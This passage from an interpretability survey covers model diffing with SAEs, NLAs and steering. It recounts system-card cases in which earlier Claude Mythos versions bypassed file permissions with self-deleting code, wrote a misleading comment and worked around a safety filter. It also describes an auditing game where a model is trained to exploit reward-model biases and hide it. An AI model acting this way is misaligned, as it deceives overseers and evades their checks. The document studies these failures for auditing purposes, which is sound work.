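### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview combines SAEs, NLAs and steering. Many of its examples come from earlier versions of the model that took reckless actions to finish a task. In one, the model got around file permissions with code that deleted itself afterward. The model wrote in a code comment that the deletion was to keep later file comparisons clean, but features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active as it wrote this. Its text also gave some reason for suspicion, since it had called the plan "sneaky".

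A second example is harder to interpret. After a safety filter blocked a risky setting, the model planned a workaround, and features for evasion and secrecy became active although the text mentioned neither. Yet the NLA described the model as treating the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic interprets the features as representing the act of bypassing a check, not a judgment that this was wrong. An auditor who saw only the feature labels could have concluded that the model knew it was misbehaving.

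Steering the model with emotion vectors had effects that would be hard to guess from its behavior. Adding vectors for calm emotions made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions, while vectors for frustration or caution had the opposite effect. Positive emotion vectors were also more active before destructive actions in unsteered transcripts.

Anthropic had less success explaining what post-training had changed. It gave the base model and the final model the same partly completed transcripts and compared what they did next. The final model cheated on tasks and took overeager actions more often, while its deception and destructive actions decreased modestly. But Anthropic couldn't trace these changes to particular features. The effect of steering a feature often changed during training, and that effect had no clear relation to how much the feature's activation had changed.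 Vetter and colleagues had found something similar in smaller models. In some cases, a simple text search of the training data found examples that had directly rewarded the changed behavior.

The two ways of reading activations also disagreed about one training episode. The NLA repeatedly described reasoning about how the work would be graded, which the model's text never mentioned, but the SAE showed no feature for it. Anthropic trusts the NLA here because the theme recurred on so many tokens, and suspects that the SAE's dictionary was too small. That is plausible, but nobody can confirm it without ground truth. Anthropic also did not test whether the supposed reasoning affected the model's behavior.

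### Comparisons between released models

The Sonnet 4.5 feature analysis compared checkpoints of one model, and the Mythos Preview feature analysis compared that model with its own base. Neither matched a released model's features with its predecessor's. Anthropic does compare some internal scores between releases. For example, emotion probes suggested that Mythos Preview represented its own circumstances less negatively than earlier models did.

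*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes a more recent comparison from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. The card reports how often internal readings linked evaluation awareness to a choice the model made. An AI investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored the evidence. The share above the threshold was 43% for Mythos 5.2 and 35% for its predecessor, Mythos 5.1.

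This directly compares a successor with its predecessor, but only on one property chosen in advance. The difference could partly reflect how well the tools work on each model. The more serious objection, which cheema raises, is that the card gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changes the model's behavior, or in which direction. A judge's opinion that awareness shaped a choice is weaker evidence than the steering tests on Sonnet 4.5.

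These assessments still rely heavily on behavior. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic ranked the model against earlier ones by its behavior in tests. Anthropic used internal analysis to add that the model seemed aware that its reckless actions were transgressive. In September, its card for Mythos 5.1 reported greater uncertainty because models had misbehaved in cybersecurity tests.

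### An auditing game with a known answer

Auditors of real models have no known answer to check their findings against, so in 2025 Marks and colleagues made a model with a hidden objective for auditors to find. They trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, which score answers during training, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of the biases and conceal that it was doing so. To succeed, an auditor has to discover both the odd habits and that the model has learned that they exploit errors in the reward model.

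Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recount that success in earlier versions of this game depended on access to the training data. AI agents could win with an SAE trained on data that included the invented documents, but failed with one trained without them. The SAE may therefore have served mainly as a way to search the data.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game with agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They trained both the SAE and the NLA only on general text:

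| What the agents could search | Effect of adding the NLA | Effect of adding the SAE |
|---|---|---|
| No training data | Agents could find the root cause | No reliable improvement |
| All training data | More wins | No reliable improvement |
| Pretraining data only | No benefit | No reliable improvement |

In the last case, agents often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost at once. When given all the data, they tended to search the later training stages, which didn't contain the documents. A developer who has the training data and a good guess about where to look may therefore gain little from examining the model's internals.

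The NLA's success also depended on favorable choices. The researchers read a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias, and the descriptions from an NLA at a later layer didn't mention reward models. They also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from internals, because they thought the old rules undervalued it. And since the verbalizer started as a copy of the trained model, it had already learned about the Oxford study, so its descriptions may have drawn on that knowledge as well as on the activation it was reading. The descriptions still reveal something the model had learned, but they are weaker evidence of what the model was representing at that moment.

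The NLA didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits the agents found. The agents could find those by talking to the model. The NLA mainly helped them connect the habits to their common cause.

### Choosing a method for each kind of difference

| Difference | Comparing answers | Comparing internals |
|---|---|---|
| Length, tone, formatting or error rate | Well suited, and a simple count can often confirm the result | Rarely worth the effort |
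| Harmful behavior on ordinary prompts | Well suited, if someone reads the rare differences too | Useful for finding a cause |
| An unstated assumption or suspicion | Works only if the prompts make it affect the answers | Well suited, but hard to verify |
| Behavior with an unknown trigger | Works only if the prompts happen to include the trigger | Sometimes finds traces in the weights or activations |
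| The reason for a change | Can suggest explanations to test | Suggests hypotheses, though a search of the training data may be quicker |

A developer should usually compare the models' answers before their internals, and include logit diff amplification in that first comparison if both models use the same tokens. Comparing internals is then most useful for finding out what to test next. For example, the toxic persona latent was more active in the reward-hacking version of GPT-4o, whose faults showed up on some behavioral tests but not on the main one. If Kempf and colleagues had found a gender feature in the fine-tuned Gemma model, they could have written prompts whose answers would depend on the user's gender, and learned whether the model's assumption about gender affected users.
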